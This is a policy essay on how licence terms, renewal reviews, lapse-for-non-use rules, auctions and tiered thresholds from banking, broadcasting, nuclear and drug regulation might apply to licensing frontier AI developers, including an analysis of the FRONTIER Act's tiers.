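The Bank gave up £900,000 in interest on the loan of 1800, calculated at 5 percent. The government was at war in most of these years and needed the money quickly. It often renewed the charter long before it had to, which repeatedly postponed the expiry date before any rival could prepare for it. Refusing to renew would also have been expensive, because the government could end the charter only by repaying its debt to the Bank, and each new loan increased that debt.

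The monopoly on large banks survived five charter renewals, then ended in 1826 because of a banking crisis, with seven years left on the charter. Dozens of small banks had failed in the panic of December 1825. Ministers blamed the six-partner limit for keeping them weak, and pointed to Scotland, which had larger banks and fewer failures. Within a few months of the panic, Parliament allowed large banks to issue notes anywhere more than 65 miles from London.

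AI developers are unlikely to lend money to the state, but they have other things that governments want. A ministry of defence might depend on a developer's models, or want early access to new ones. If officials who rely on a company also decide whether to renew its licence, the company can offer them better access in exchange for an easy review or a longer term. An outsider would find it hard to tell such a deal from an honest decision, since the company might well deserve its licence anyway.

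### The two Banks of the United States

American politicians let two bank charters expire. Congress chartered the first Bank of the United States in 1791 for 20 years. In 1811 the House of Representatives shelved the renewal bill by 65 votes to 64. The Senate tied, and Vice-President George Clinton broke the tie by voting against renewal. Some opponents believed the Constitution gave Congress no power to create a bank. Others disliked the Bank's foreign shareholders, and state-chartered banks wanted its customers and the government's deposits.

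Here an expiry date did open a market. The number of state banks rose from about 90 in 1811 to nearly 250 in 1816, but they did not replace everything the national bank had done. During the war with Britain, most of them stopped exchanging their notes for gold and silver, and the government struggled to borrow and to move its money around the country. In 1816 Congress chartered a second Bank of the United States, again for 20 years.

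The second bank's president, Nicholas Biddle, asked for renewal in 1832, four years early. His approach resembled the Bank of England's, except that he tried to take advantage of an election rather than a war. Biddle and his allies thought that President Andrew Jackson wouldn't dare to veto the bill just before the election. Jackson vetoed it, won the election and moved the government's deposits into state banks. The federal charter expired in 1836, and the bank continued under a Pennsylvania charter until it failed in 1841.

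Expiry caused much less trouble for ordinary national banks. The National Bank Acts of 1863 and 1864 gave their charters a life of 20 years. As the first charters neared their end in 1882, Congress let banks extend them for another 20 years, and it did the same in 1902. It lengthened the term to 99 years in 1922 and removed the limit in 1927. Nobody had used the end date to bring in new banks, because they could get their own charters without waiting for an old one to expire.

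### Why so few incumbents lose

Congress refused to renew the charter of the first Bank of the United States, and Jackson vetoed the renewal of the second's. They needed no proof of misconduct and could end a bank simply because they didn't want it. WHDH lost its licence in a hearing that compared it with a rival. But the NRC checks only whether a reactor's owner meets the requirements, and since 1996 the FCC has done much the same with broadcasters. A competent incumbent passes that kind of test however good its rivals are. The political decisions were not examples of careful regulation, though, since in 1811 Congress changed the country's banking system by a single vote in each chamber.

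The incumbents that lost were also replaceable, or at least seemed to be. A group of investors was ready to run Channel 5, and the state banks already had offices and customers. But a town that dropped its cable company might have had to wait for another to buy or build a network. Refusing a reactor's renewal would mean finding another source of power for perhaps a million homes. Regulators and companies both know this, so the threat of refusal is hard to believe.

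How much disruption it causes to refuse an AI developer a new licence depends on how easily customers can switch to another model. If hospitals and ministries reach several developers' models through one piece of software, a regulator could refuse one developer without much disruption. If they have built their systems around a single model, refusal could do more immediate harm than the fault that prompted it. The regulator could reduce that harm by stopping the developer from training new models while giving customers a year to leave the old ones. But that would be too slow if the regulator refused the licence because a model already in use posed an urgent danger.

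Unless the government has capped the number of AI licences, refusing to renew one developer's licence does not directly help a newcomer, whereas taking a frequency from one broadcaster makes room for another. The newcomer still has to pass its own examination. It might pick up some of the refused developer's customers, but the remaining incumbents, which already have approved models on sale, would probably get most of them.

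Even when renewal is almost certain, an expiry date can be useful because the holder may fix problems before applying. Reactor owners, for example, must show how they will manage ageing equipment. Regular safety reviews might do the same job without an expiry date. Judging by these industries, though, adding only an expiry date to AI licences is unlikely to change which companies hold them.

### Losing a licence by not using it

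Some permissions lapse if the holder doesn't use them. Unlike ordinary renewal, lapse for non-use doesn't require the regulator to judge how good the holder is. Under the old EU rules, a medicine's authorisation lapsed if the company did not start selling it within three years, or stopped selling it for three years in a row. People in the industry call this the "sunset clause", although it ends a single authorisation rather than the law itself.

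Technopolis judged this rule "ineffectual". The version for medicines with EU-wide approval had an obvious weakness. Citeline's *EU Proposes To Chop EMA Committees, Drop Five-Year Renewals* explains that a company had to launch in at least one EU country within three years. It could sell only in Germany and still keep its permission for every other EU country. An unused authorisation also does little harm to rivals, because the authorities can approve any number of competing medicines.

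The Commission wanted to abolish both the rule and the five-year renewal. According to Abreu Advogados, however, the proposed directive kept a version of the rule and gave national authorities more discretion over when to apply it.

The reform also lets a member state ask a company to supply a medicine there, according to the law firm Osborne Clarke. If the company hasn't complied within three years, it loses its market protection in that country, the period when the law keeps generic copies off the market. The company can still sell the medicine, but others can then sell copies. When a company has been neglecting a small country, this is a more precise remedy than lapse, because removing the authorisation would leave patients with no supplier.

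American broadcasters face a stricter rule, under which a station automatically loses its licence if it stays off the air for 12 months in a row. Some owners have avoided this by switching on a transmitter for a few days each year, which restarts the 12-month count but provides almost no service to the public.

A rule against leaving licences unused can strengthen incumbents. In May 2025 the FCC began to examine whether EchoStar, which was building a fourth national mobile network in the United States, had made enough use of its spectrum. Within four months EchoStar had agreed to sell large parts of it, to AT&T for about $23 billion and to SpaceX for about $17 billion. The frequencies may well get more use as a result, but EchoStar was the newcomer, and AT&T was one of the three companies it had set out to challenge. New firms are more likely than old ones to fall behind on their plans, so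 they tend to be the first to miss a strict deadline.

In AI, lapse for non-use would matter most if a government capped the number of licences. Suppose five developers hold the only five licences. One of them stops frontier training and relies on an older, smaller model, or one buys another and shelves its research. A sixth company that is ready to start could then be shut out even though a licence is idle. Lapse would free that licence without anybody having to prove misconduct. But a company that dominates a market is using its licence, so lapse would do nothing about the four active incumbents, which would cause most of the entrenchment.

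Without a cap on the number of licences, an idle licence doesn't keep anyone else out, but there might still be a safety reason to end it. A company could pass its examination in 2028, lose its security team in 2029 and start training again in 2031 under the same licence, though it is in effect a different organisation. Another company might also buy it just for the licence, to avoid being examined itself.

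Legislators would have to define use carefully. If only public release counted, the rule would penalise a developer for holding back a dangerous model, and might push it to release a model before it was ready. Training a frontier model, testing one or running one for a limited group of customers should all count. Serving a few token customers should not be enough, or developers would do the minimum needed to keep their licences, as the silent radio stations did.

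Three years would also be far too long for an industry whose leading models can go out of date within months. A limit of twelve months without training or operating a frontier model would identify a dormant incumbent much sooner. But a start-up that has just won its first licence may need longer than that to raise money and get chips, so its twelve months should start later, perhaps when it begins its first large training run. It would need a deadline for beginning that run, because otherwise an established company could set up a new subsidiary and hold a place indefinitely without training anything.

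## How long a licence should last and what renewal should test

A short licence gives rivals frequent chances to replace its holder, but it discourages the holder from building anything that pays off after the licence ends. A long licence does the reverse. When the FCC opened military radar frequencies in the 3.5 GHz band to businesses, it planned three-year licences, with no promise of renewal after a company's second term. Milgrom, Weyl and Zhang (2017), in *Redesigning Spectrum Licenses*, report that industry groups objected because some network equipment takes longer than three years to pay for itself. In 2018 the FCC switched to ten-year renewable licences.

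Suppose a radio mast costs $1 million and earns $250,000 a year, so it pays for itself in four years. A company with a three-year spectrum licence and no promise of renewal would not build it. With a ten-year licence, the company would build masts for the first six years and then stop. Milgrom and colleagues call a licence near its end a "lame duck". A strong expectation of renewal solves that problem, but it also lets the incumbent keep the frequencies for as long as it likes.

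### Bidding for a monopoly

The economist Harold Demsetz made the classic case for competitive bidding in *Why Regulate Utilities?* (1968). A town may need only one electricity network, but several companies can still compete for the right to run it. If the contract goes to the company that promises customers the lowest price, and enough companies bid without colluding, the price should end up close to cost without a regulator setting it. The companies must bid on the price to customers, because if they offer the town a lump sum instead, the winner will charge a monopoly price and the town will share the proceeds.

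Demsetz set aside long-lived equipment and uncertainty about the future as complications. Williamson (1976) replied that they largely determine whether bidding works. Nobody can write a contract that covers everything that might happen to a cable network over 15 years, so the company and the town will have to renegotiate. By then the town depends on the company, and officials may not want to admit that they chose badly. Williamson studied Oakland, California, where the winning cable company ran into trouble and got easier terms from the city.

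Short contracts avoid some of the renegotiation, but they work only if challengers can compete with the incumbent on equal terms each time. Williamson doubted they could. The incumbent's employees know the quirks of the equipment and how to work with one another, and a challenger has to hire them or learn this itself. The challenger may also need to buy the network, and the two companies will disagree about what it is worth. An incumbent that expects a low price has little reason to maintain the network. Williamson concluded that bidding alone was unlikely to work well for cable television, though he thought it might in industries with less specialised equipment.

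In *Repeated auctions of incentive contracts, investment and bidding parity* (1987, published in a journal in 1988), Laffont and Tirole asked when a regulator should favour the incumbent. In their model, the regulator hires a firm for the first of two periods, the firm invests, and the regulator may replace it for the second. The right policy depends on whether a successor could use the investment.

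Suppose a cable company can spend $13 million on equipment that will save $8 million in this licence term and $8 million in the next. The investment is worthwhile because it saves $16 million in total. But if the company has only a 50 percent chance of renewal, and its successor would get the equipment for nothing, it expects to save only $12 million and won't invest. It needs at least a 62.5 percent chance of renewal, and the regulator can raise the chance to that level by favouring the company in the next round.

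If the savings instead come from skills that would leave with the company, its successor would gain nothing from them. The company therefore already takes full account of the investment's value, and the regulator doesn't need to favour it. The regulator may even want to favour the challenger, because the incumbent's lower costs would otherwise let it win without bidding hard. Laffont and Tirole were fairly pessimistic about replacing incumbents when large investments are involved, even under the best policy.

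An AI developer that lost its licence would keep most of what it had built. It could rent its chips to other companies or use them for smaller models, whereas a cable company that lost its franchise could do little with the wires it had laid. Investors would still want some security, because a data centre planned for frontier training might earn less from other work. But large cloud companies write off their servers over about five or six years, so investors' need for security doesn't justify licences that last decades.

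### A licence whose holder names the price

In *Ownership of the Means of Production* (2016), the economists Glen Weyl and Anthony Lee Zhang looked for a compromise between short and long licences, drawing on a tax that Arnold Harberger proposed in 1965. Under their scheme, the licence never expires, but its holder must name a price and sell to anyone who offers it. The holder also pays the government a regular fee, set as a percentage of the named price. Naming a high price deters buyers but raises the fee.

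Let *v* be what the licence is really worth to its holder, *V* the price it names, *q(V)* the chance that somebody buys at that price, and τ the fee rate. The holder pays τ*V* whether or not it sells. It can expect to end up with:

*v* + *q(V)*(*V* − *v*) − τ*V* = (1 − τ)*v* + (*V* − *v*)(*q(V)* − τ)

Only the last product depends on the named price, *V*. Suppose the government sets τ equal to *q(v)*, the chance of a sale when the holder names its true value, *v*. If the holder names more than *v*, the first bracket is positive, but the chance of a sale is at most τ, so the second bracket is zero or negative. If it names less than *v*, the first bracket is negative and the second is zero or positive. The product is therefore never above zero, and it is zero when *V* = *v*, so the holder can do no better than name its true value.

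Suppose the licence is worth $60 million to its holder, and the one potential buyer values it at somewhere between zero and $100 million, with every amount equally likely. At a price of $60 million, the chance of a sale is 40 percent. The table shows the holder's best price at different fee rates.

| Fee rate | Price named | Chance of a sale |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $80 million | 20% |
| 20% | $70 million | 30% |
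| 40% | $60 million | 40% |
| 60% | $50 million | 50% |

Suppose a licence is worth $60 million to its holder. With no fee, the holder asks for $80 million and turns away buyers who would pay $70 million. With a fee of 60 percent of the asking price, it asks for less than $60 million to reduce the fee, and may have to sell to somebody who values the licence less than it does. With a 40 percent fee, asking for $60 million leaves the holder with an expected $36 million after the fee, compared with $32 million if it asks for either $80 million or $40 million.

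The fee also discourages investment. If the holder raises the resource's value by a dollar, it can raise its price by a dollar, but its fee rises too. At a rate of 40 percent it keeps only 60 cents, so the best rate is lower than the one that produces honest prices. The best rate is still always above zero, because a small fee discourages only investments that were barely worth making, while it allows some sales that are worth a lot. In the 2016 simulations the best rate was about 2.5 percent a year, roughly half the rate at which such assets normally change hands, and it raised the value the assets produced by about 4 percent. Milgrom and colleagues suggested 10 to 20 percent a year for the 3.5 GHz band.

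A single fee rate can't suit every licence holder. If the licence in the example were worth $80 million to its holder, a 20 percent fee would lead the holder to name that value as its price, but a 40 percent fee would push the named price down to $70 million.

In *Depreciating Licenses*, Weyl and Zhang (2021) replaced the named price with regular auctions. At each auction, the government takes back a share of the licence and the incumbent keeps the rest. If the share is 30 percent, an incumbent that bids $90 million against a rival's $80 million keeps the licence and pays the government 30 percent of the rival's bid, or $24 million. If the rival bids $100 million instead, it buys the licence for $90 million, with $63 million going to the incumbent and $27 million to the government. The incumbent's stake gives it a limited advantage.

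In the 2016 design, the holder names its true value when τ = *q(v)*, but in the auction version the incumbent bids above its true value at any share below 100 percent, though by less as the share rises. Having to buy back part of the licence each period discourages slow investments most. If the share is 10 percent and an investment pays off five periods later, the holder has to buy back that share six times before it benefits, so it acts as if it will receive 0.9⁶, or 53 percent, of the investment's value.

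### Why a safety permission should not go to the highest bidder

A depreciating licence suits a resource that only one company can use at a time. Weyl and Zhang also assume that who holds the licence makes no difference to outsiders, but governments would license frontier AI precisely because it does. Suppose two developers could each earn $100 million from a licence before paying for safety. One would spend $30 million on testing and security, and the other $5 million. The careful developer would pay up to $70 million for the licence and the careless one up to $95 million, so the careless one would win an auction.

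Weyl and Zhang mention that the government could tax or subsidise bids to account for harm to others. For AI, the government would have to price each bidder's chance of causing a catastrophe, which nobody can estimate with much confidence. A forced sale at the named price could also transfer the permission to a company the regulator had never examined.

An auction could also strengthen an incumbent when the number of licences is limited. Suppose the incumbent earns $100 million a year alone but would earn $50 million if a rival entered, and the rival would earn $30 million. The rival would pay up to $30 million a year for the last licence, but the incumbent would pay up to $50 million to keep the rival out, even if it left the licence unused.

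If a government insists on capping the number of licences, it should examine the applicants first and let only those that pass bid for one. It would also have to stop companies from buying licences just to keep others out. Without a cap, it would not need an auction, because every developer that passes could have a licence.

Without a cap on the number of licences, a rival can apply for its own without waiting for the incumbent's to expire, so shorter terms don't let it in any sooner. They may even hurt a smaller rival once it has a licence, because renewal takes a larger share of its budget. If each renewal cost $6 million, a developer with a budget of $100 million a year would spend 6 percent of it on yearly renewals, or an average of 1.5 percent a year if it renewed every four years. A developer with $4 billion a year would spend only 0.15 percent on yearly renewals. Without a cap, then,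 the length of a licence should depend mainly on how quickly the regulator's knowledge of the developer goes out of date.

### Reviews without an end date

British and French regulators keep their knowledge of reactors up to date through periodic reviews rather than fixed expiry dates. A British nuclear site licence runs indefinitely, but the operator must regularly review its safety case (the written argument that the plant is safe), normally with a full review every ten years. French law also sets no fixed lifetime for a reactor but requires a re-examination every ten years.

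The French reviews can be very demanding. In February 2021 the regulator set conditions for running 32 of the country's oldest reactors beyond 40 years. It had asked the operator, EDF, to bring them as close as it reasonably could to the safety objectives for the newest design. The reactors are similar, so EDF and the regulator could deal with many questions for all of them at once before reviewing each one separately.

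American reactor licences have an expiry date, but the renewal review is narrower. It focuses on how the plant manages ageing equipment, and most of the plant's other safety requirements carry over. American reactors can also run past their expiry dates while they wait for a renewal decision, as Indian Point's did, so a late decision has much the same result in both systems. The choice of safety standard therefore seems to matter more than whether a licence has an end date.

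Regulators can also act between reviews. In March 2018 a reactor at Hunterston B in Scotland shut down for an inspection, which found more cracks in its graphite core. It did not restart until August 2020, after the British regulator had accepted a new safety case, and only for a limited period.

When a nuclear plant's licence has no end date, the plant can usually keep running while the regulator and the operator argue about improvements. The French regulator let EDF spread some of the required work over several years after each review. A licence that expires strengthens the regulator's position, because the holder needs its approval to continue, though a regulator that can order changes and enforce them needs the threat of expiry less.

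### Licensing the developer and approving the model

Ten years between reviews would be far too long for AI, but the right interval differs for a company and a model. *Licensing Frontier AI Development* (Smith, 2024) describes a system with separate licences for the data centre, the training and the release. Under it, Microsoft would need a licence for the data centre where OpenAI trained a model, and OpenAI would need one licence to train the model and another to release it. Smith argues that regulating only the release would miss some dangers, because someone could steal a powerful model during training.

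A developer licence should cover matters that affect every model the company makes, such as security, management and the quality of its testing. These usually change over years, though a takeover or the loss of a safety team can change them suddenly. A model approval should cover what a particular model can do and how well its safeguards work. An old, unchanged model can become more dangerous if somebody finds a new way around its safeguards.

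How long models stay in service gives some idea of how long an approval needs to last. OpenAI offered GPT-4 in ChatGPT from March 2023 to April 2025, just over two years. Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus in March 2024 and retired it after 22 months. OpenAI launched GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and withdrew it from its API less than five months later. These are only three examples, and they exclude models that lasted longer because their developers had no reason to withdraw them. A five-year approval would have outlasted all three models, while a two-year approval would have needed renewal only to cover GPT-4's last few weeks.

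Frequent model approvals might also encourage developers to behave well. Carpenter and Ezell point out that a drug company has strong reasons to maintain its reputation with the regulator, because much of its profit will come from drugs that still need approval. Similarly, an AI developer seeking approval for a new model every few months would have more to lose from a bad relationship with the regulator than a company whose next decision was four years away.

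A drug's active molecule stays the same after approval, but a developer can train an AI model further or connect it to new tools. Carpenter and Ezell list the difficulty of defining the regulated product among the problems with copying drug regulation. Companies might delay security fixes if every small update needed a new approval, but if no update did, a developer could get a weak model approved and then make it much stronger. The approval should state which changes require new tests, such as a large gain on the regulator's own tests of cyberattack skills.

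### A sample renewal cycle

One reasonable arrangement would combine a four-year developer licence with two-year model approvals. Four years is long enough for a company to raise money and train several models, but short enough that it won't have become a completely different organisation since the regulator examined it. The exact lengths are a matter of judgement, and a regulator could change them after the first few renewals.

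| Month of the 48-month licence | What happens |
|---|---|
| 30 | The regulator publishes the standard it will apply |
| 36 | The developer applies, with test results, security audits and a record of incidents |
| 42 | The regulator issues a draft decision and lists any faults |
| 45 | Deadline for the developer to correct the faults |
| 47 | The regulator gives its decision, with written reasons |
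| 48 | The old licence ends |

At renewal, the developer should have to show that it meets the standard, so that the regulator doesn't end up like the town councils that couldn't prove their cable company's faults in court. This gives officials a lot of discretion, so the developer should be able to appeal to someone outside the regulator. If the regulator wants to revoke a licence before it expires, the burden of proof should move to the regulator, because the developer has already passed its examination.

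Renewal applicants should meet the same standard as first-time applicants applying on the same date. If an incumbent could renew in 2032 under 2028 rules while a newcomer had to meet 2032 rules, the incumbent would have a cheaper licence just because it arrived first. The standard should specify a result, for example that a skilled team of outside testers fails to steal the model's weights, so that a small company could find a cheaper way to meet it. If the standard copied the leading developer's practices instead, that company could make it harder to meet by spending more.

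An incumbent has four years of results, which a newcomer lacks. The regulator should compare the developer's predictions about its models with what happened after release. A company that repeatedly missed dangerous abilities in testing probably shouldn't get credit for experience. The regulator should treat a good record as evidence that the company meets the standard, but it should not add the extra credit for having held a licence that the FCC gave broadcasters.

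When the regulator misses its own deadline, a developer that applied on time should be able to keep its approved models in service, since hospitals and other customers have done nothing wrong. It could also continue training new frontier models for up to six months, but should then have to stop until it gets a decision. This is harsh on a blameless company, and in a bad year it might halt training at several companies at once. But without the six-month limit, a shortage of examiners would hurt only newcomers. The limit would give large developers a reason to lobby for more examiners, who could also handle first applications.

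Renewing a model approval can be much quicker. The regulator would rerun the important tests with the latest attack methods and look at what had gone wrong since release. It wouldn't need to repeat tests whose results couldn't have changed. A serious incident or a newly discovered ability should start this review early. Smith also recommends continuous testing after release, which would give the regulator much of the evidence before the two years were up.

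### When a dominant developer fails

Suppose a developer with 40 percent of business customers is due to renew its licence in 2032. The examiners find that an employee could copy its most powerful model without anyone noticing. The developer promises to fix this but misses the month-45 deadline. Millions of people use its models every day, and some hospitals have built their records systems around one of them.

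Shutting everything down in month 48 would hurt customers without fixing the fault, because the company would still have the weights on its computers. The regulator could instead refuse the licence, ban new frontier training, and put outside security staff in the company. Approved models could run for another year while customers moved. The company could apply again as soon as it had fixed the fault, but it would have to pass the full examination like any other applicant.

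Moving the customers would be difficult. The other developers serve 60 percent of the market, so they would need about two-thirds more capacity to take on the remaining 40 percent. They couldn't build that many data centres in a year, but the failed company could rent them its chips as its customers left. Williamson's problem of valuing the old company's equipment would come up again, but companies already rent AI chips to one another, so there would be market prices to use.

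The politics might be even harder than the engineering. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed the older GPT-4o from ChatGPT. So many users complained that it brought GPT-4o back for paying customers within days. Those users had lost only one model, and the same company had given them a newer one. A regulator that took away all of a company's models would face far more pressure, some of it from other parts of the government.

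Planning for a refused renewal in advance would help. Since 2010, American law has required the largest banks to file plans for their own orderly failure, known as living wills. A large AI developer could file a similar plan with each renewal application. The plan would identify substitutes for each model, explain how customers could move their data, and state how long critical users such as hospitals would need. The regulator should test parts of the plan, because an untested plan won't make a refusal any more believable. Small developers could skip the plan until enough people depended on them.

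If a model already in use could help people attack a power grid, the regulator would have to act within hours. It might be able to block the dangerous requests, or limit access to hospitals and other customers whose identity it had checked. If neither worked, it would have to shut the model down. Customers with a tested backup would suffer least.

### Open weights

Expiry hardly works for open weights. An approval might end after two years, but copies people had downloaded would keep working. Even a limited release can be impossible to reverse. In February 2023 Meta shared the weights of its first LLaMA model with selected researchers, and within about a week someone had leaked them to the public.

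A regulator would still have some control over the companies that run open models for others. After the Chinese developer DeepSeek published its R1 model in January 2025, Microsoft and Amazon offered it on their cloud services within days. If a similar model proved dangerous, the regulator could order large cloud companies to stop hosting it. This would cut off many ordinary users, but not someone with a private copy and enough chips to run it, who might well be the person the regulator was worried about.

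Approval to publish a model's weights is permanent in a way that other approvals aren't. The regulator should test what a skilled person could do after removing the safeguards and training the model further, and leave a margin for better future methods. When it is unsure, it could approve the model for use through the developer's own service and decide about the weights six months later. If something went wrong in the meantime, the developer could still switch the model off.

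A six-month wait before publication would hurt competition, since it would triple the three-month lag that Epoch AI estimated for open models. The regulator should require the wait only for models that are close to a dangerous level of ability and let developers publish weaker ones immediately.

Renewal of the developer's own licence still matters because the company has to show that it can be trusted with its next release. If the developer fails to do so, other companies that build on its published weights shouldn't automatically lose their approvals. A start-up may have added its own safeguards, and it had no part in the developer's failure. The regulator should re-examine the start-up's product only if the fault is in the weights.

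## Lighter duties below a threshold

Licence renewal and most other safety duties take a larger share of a small developer's budget than of a large one's. A tiered threshold reduces that difference by applying the heavier duties only to companies or models above a set line. This helps new companies while they are small and lets the regulator concentrate on the developers most likely to build something dangerous, but there is a risk that a small company will do so first.

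The effect of a threshold depends on the requirements that apply above it. A developer has a much stronger reason to stay below the threshold if crossing it means waiting for a licence than if it means filling in more forms.

### What each kind of threshold measures

With a training-compute threshold, developers know in advance which rules will apply, but compute becomes a worse guide to capability as training methods improve. In comments on a draft report by California's working group on frontier models, LawAI warned that a compute threshold could also become obsolete because of distillation, in which a developer trains a small model to imitate a larger one, and because models increasingly use extra computing while answering questions.

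A developer could also avoid the threshold through distillation, by keeping a large model in-house and selling only a small one that imitates it. The EU's AI Act makes this harder by counting the computing used to generate artificial training data. The definition in the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) does not mention artificial data.

Revenue is easy to check and gives a fair idea of what a company can afford to spend on compliance, but it is a poor measure of danger. Safe Superintelligence, a laboratory that OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024, reached a valuation of $32 billion without selling anything. A revenue threshold can also encourage a company to delay a product or let a partner sell it to stay below the line, even though the rule is meant to help competition.

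A spending threshold covers laboratories that have no product. It is harder to check, because a company can book a researcher's salary as product work or get chips from an investor at below the market price. It also exempts a company that has learned to do the same work for less money.

Capability is closest to the danger the law is meant to prevent, since a model that can help an amateur make a pathogen is dangerous whoever trained it. But nobody knows a model's capabilities for certain until after training, and a small developer has to spend money finding out whether it is exempt. A developer that would prefer to stay below the threshold also has little reason to look hard for dangerous abilities.

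*Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommends using compute only as a first filter, to pick out models that deserve a closer look. The developer's obligations would then depend on test results. LawAI similarly preferred compute, combined with other measures, to thresholds based on the developer. This seems sensible, provided the filter catches the dangerous models.

### The FRONTIER Act's three tiers

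The federal draft that Obernolte and Trahan published in June 2026 placed its heavier duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that even the draft's basic category of "frontier developer" had a revenue requirement, which the state laws lacked. A laboratory funded by investors rather than revenue could therefore have trained a frontier model without having any duties under the draft.

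The July bill removed revenue as a criterion for the lowest tier and added spending as a criterion for the two higher ones. One sponsor, Florida Republican Scott Franklin, explained that "not every AI developer should be regulated the same way" (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026).

A developer enters the lowest tier when it starts training a model using more than 10^26 operations. The bill as introduced misprints this as ten multiplied by 26, or 260 operations, but the summary from the Office of Rep. Trahan gives the correct figure. To reach a higher tier, a developer must meet both a revenue test and a spending test, which cover the previous 36 months and include its affiliates. The calculation is repeated on the first day of every month.

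| Tier | Revenue over 36 months | AI spending over 36 months | Duties added at this tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No minimum | No minimum | Publish a report with each new or substantially changed frontier model; report serious incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | Above $50 million | At least $1 billion | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire an outside auditor every year; register every year; send regular summaries of risks from internal use |
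| Very large | Above $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Hire a government-licensed verification organisation for continuous assessment |

Each tier also carries the duties of those below it. A "large" developer's auditor checks whether the company has followed its own safety framework. The framework has to meet federal minimum requirements, but no outsider judges whether it is good enough for that company's models. For a "very large" developer, an outside assessor makes that judgment at least every six months, by asking whether the precautions leave a model's expected benefits greater than its catastrophic risks.

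Registration at the large tier resembles a licence, because a developer "may not develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model without a current disclosure statement. But the company only has to file the statement and pay a fee, and the bill gives officials no power to reject the statement. The penalty for not filing is $10,000 a day, or $3.65 million a year, which is small for a company that has spent $1 billion. Only the organisations doing the assessments need a real licence under the bill.

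The Commerce Secretary's emergency orders can reach developers in every tier. If a very large developer's assessor finds an imminent catastrophic risk, the assessor must tell the Secretary within 72 hours, which might lead to an order. No outsider has that duty for smaller developers. *Congress moves at tech pace* estimates that the top tier contains about five companies.

Once the law is in full operation, a developer that first qualifies as large has 90 days to publish its framework, hire an auditor and register. That is a short time for a start-up, though it can tell from the monthly calculation when it is approaching the threshold.

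The new Under Secretary for AI Security would have to review all the thresholds at least every two years, but could only raise them. The Under Secretary must consider improvements in training methods and chips, which will often be a reason to lower the compute threshold. *Congress moves at tech pace* recommends giving the Under Secretary the power to lower thresholds.

Lowering a threshold would be fair to developers if it came with the same notice as other changes. The bill already protects developers from surprises, because a change takes effect at least 180 days after publication and applies only to later obligations. The argument for letting officials only raise thresholds is that a developer planning its next model can be sure an official won't bring it under heavier rules, and that only Congress can extend the law to more companies.

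The July numbers may not be final. According to Targeted News Service, Trahan released a summary of a revised bill on 19 November, with the full text to follow. Hashim and colleagues report that Obernolte has not formally joined the revision. They mention no change to the tiers or the review.

### Sorting four developers

The table applies the July rules to four invented companies.

| Developer | Largest training run | Revenue over 36 months | AI spending over 36 months | Tier |
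|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ash | 5 × 10^26 | $20 billion | $40 billion | Very large |
| Birch | 2 × 10^26 | $300 million | $1.5 billion | Large |
| Cedar | 3 × 10^26 | None | $2 billion | Frontier developer |
| Elm | 4 × 10^25 | $30 million | $90 million | Not covered |

Cedar has spent more than Birch and trained a larger model, yet it has fewer duties. If it starts selling access and takes in $51 million, it will become a large developer at the start of the next month. If it keeps the model for its own research, it could spend $20 billion and stay in the lowest tier. It wouldn't have to publish a report on the model either, because that duty begins only when a developer makes a model available to others. It would still have to report serious incidents, such as the theft of its weights.

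The July bill closes only part of the June draft's gap. The simplest fix would be to drop the revenue test for large developers and keep the spending test. A company that can spend $1 billion on AI can afford an auditor, whether or not it has customers. Changing the "and" between the two tests to "or" would also cover Cedar, but it would cover a start-up with $60 million in revenue that had spent only $200 million.

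Companies might also try to split up to stay below the threshold. The bill adds together the revenue and spending of affiliates, but it defines an affiliate as a company that controls another, or is controlled by it, "through an intermediary". Read literally, this excludes a parent that owns a laboratory directly. A court would probably not read the definition so literally, but Congress could fix it with a two-word change.

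### State and European thresholds

The state thresholds still matter because the revised federal bill would leave stronger state laws in force. The June draft might have overridden all three, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

| Law | Compute line | Who has the heavier duties |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | 10^26 | Developers with revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year |
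| New York, RAISE Act as amended | 10^26 | Developers with revenue above $500 million a year |
| Illinois, SB 315 | 10^26 | Large developers, under a definition close to the other two |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | Every provider of a model above the line |

New York first tried a spending test. The bill its legislature passed in June 2025 applied to developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing to train frontier models. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing on amendments that brought it close to California's law and added that law's revenue test. Cedar would have had all the duties under the original bill but is exempt from the heavier ones under the amended version.

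California's test is based on the previous calendar year, so it can be slow to identify a company that grows quickly. A developer whose sales rise sharply in January 2027 won't count as large until January 2028, when its first successful model may already be out of date. The federal bill's monthly calculation can identify such a company sooner. Its lowest revenue threshold, $50 million over three years, averages less than $17 million a year. Birch is therefore a large developer under the federal bill but not in California.

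The European Union bases its threshold on the model. A general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to pose "systemic risk", and its provider must assess and reduce those risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. All four invented companies would have these duties if they offered their models in Europe, including Elm, which has no duties in America. The EU's voluntary code of practice lets smaller companies meet these duties in simpler ways but does not exempt them.

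At the illustrative price of $3 per chip-hour, a run of 2 × 10^25 operations costs about $17 million. A company with that budget has broadly the same duties in Europe as Google, which is hard on entrants. However, the European threshold is more flexible than the American ones. A provider whose model is above it can try to show that the model poses no systemic risk. The European Commission can designate a model below it as posing systemic risk, using evidence such as test results or the number of users, and can raise or lower the threshold.

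European guidance also helps companies that build on other people's models. As a rule, the Commission treats a company that modifies a model as the provider of a new model only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. A start-up that adapts an open model for accountants will rarely use anywhere near that much.

### How a fixed compute line ages

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined many tests of AI into a single scale, which let them compare models that had never taken the same test. They estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability was falling about sixfold a year. If a model needs 10^26 operations today, the number needed for an equally capable one after *t* years is:

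10^26 / 6^*t*

| Years after the law passes | Operations needed | Cost at $3 per chip-hour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | $83 million |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10^25 | $14 million |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10^24 | $2.3 million |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10^23 | $390,000 |

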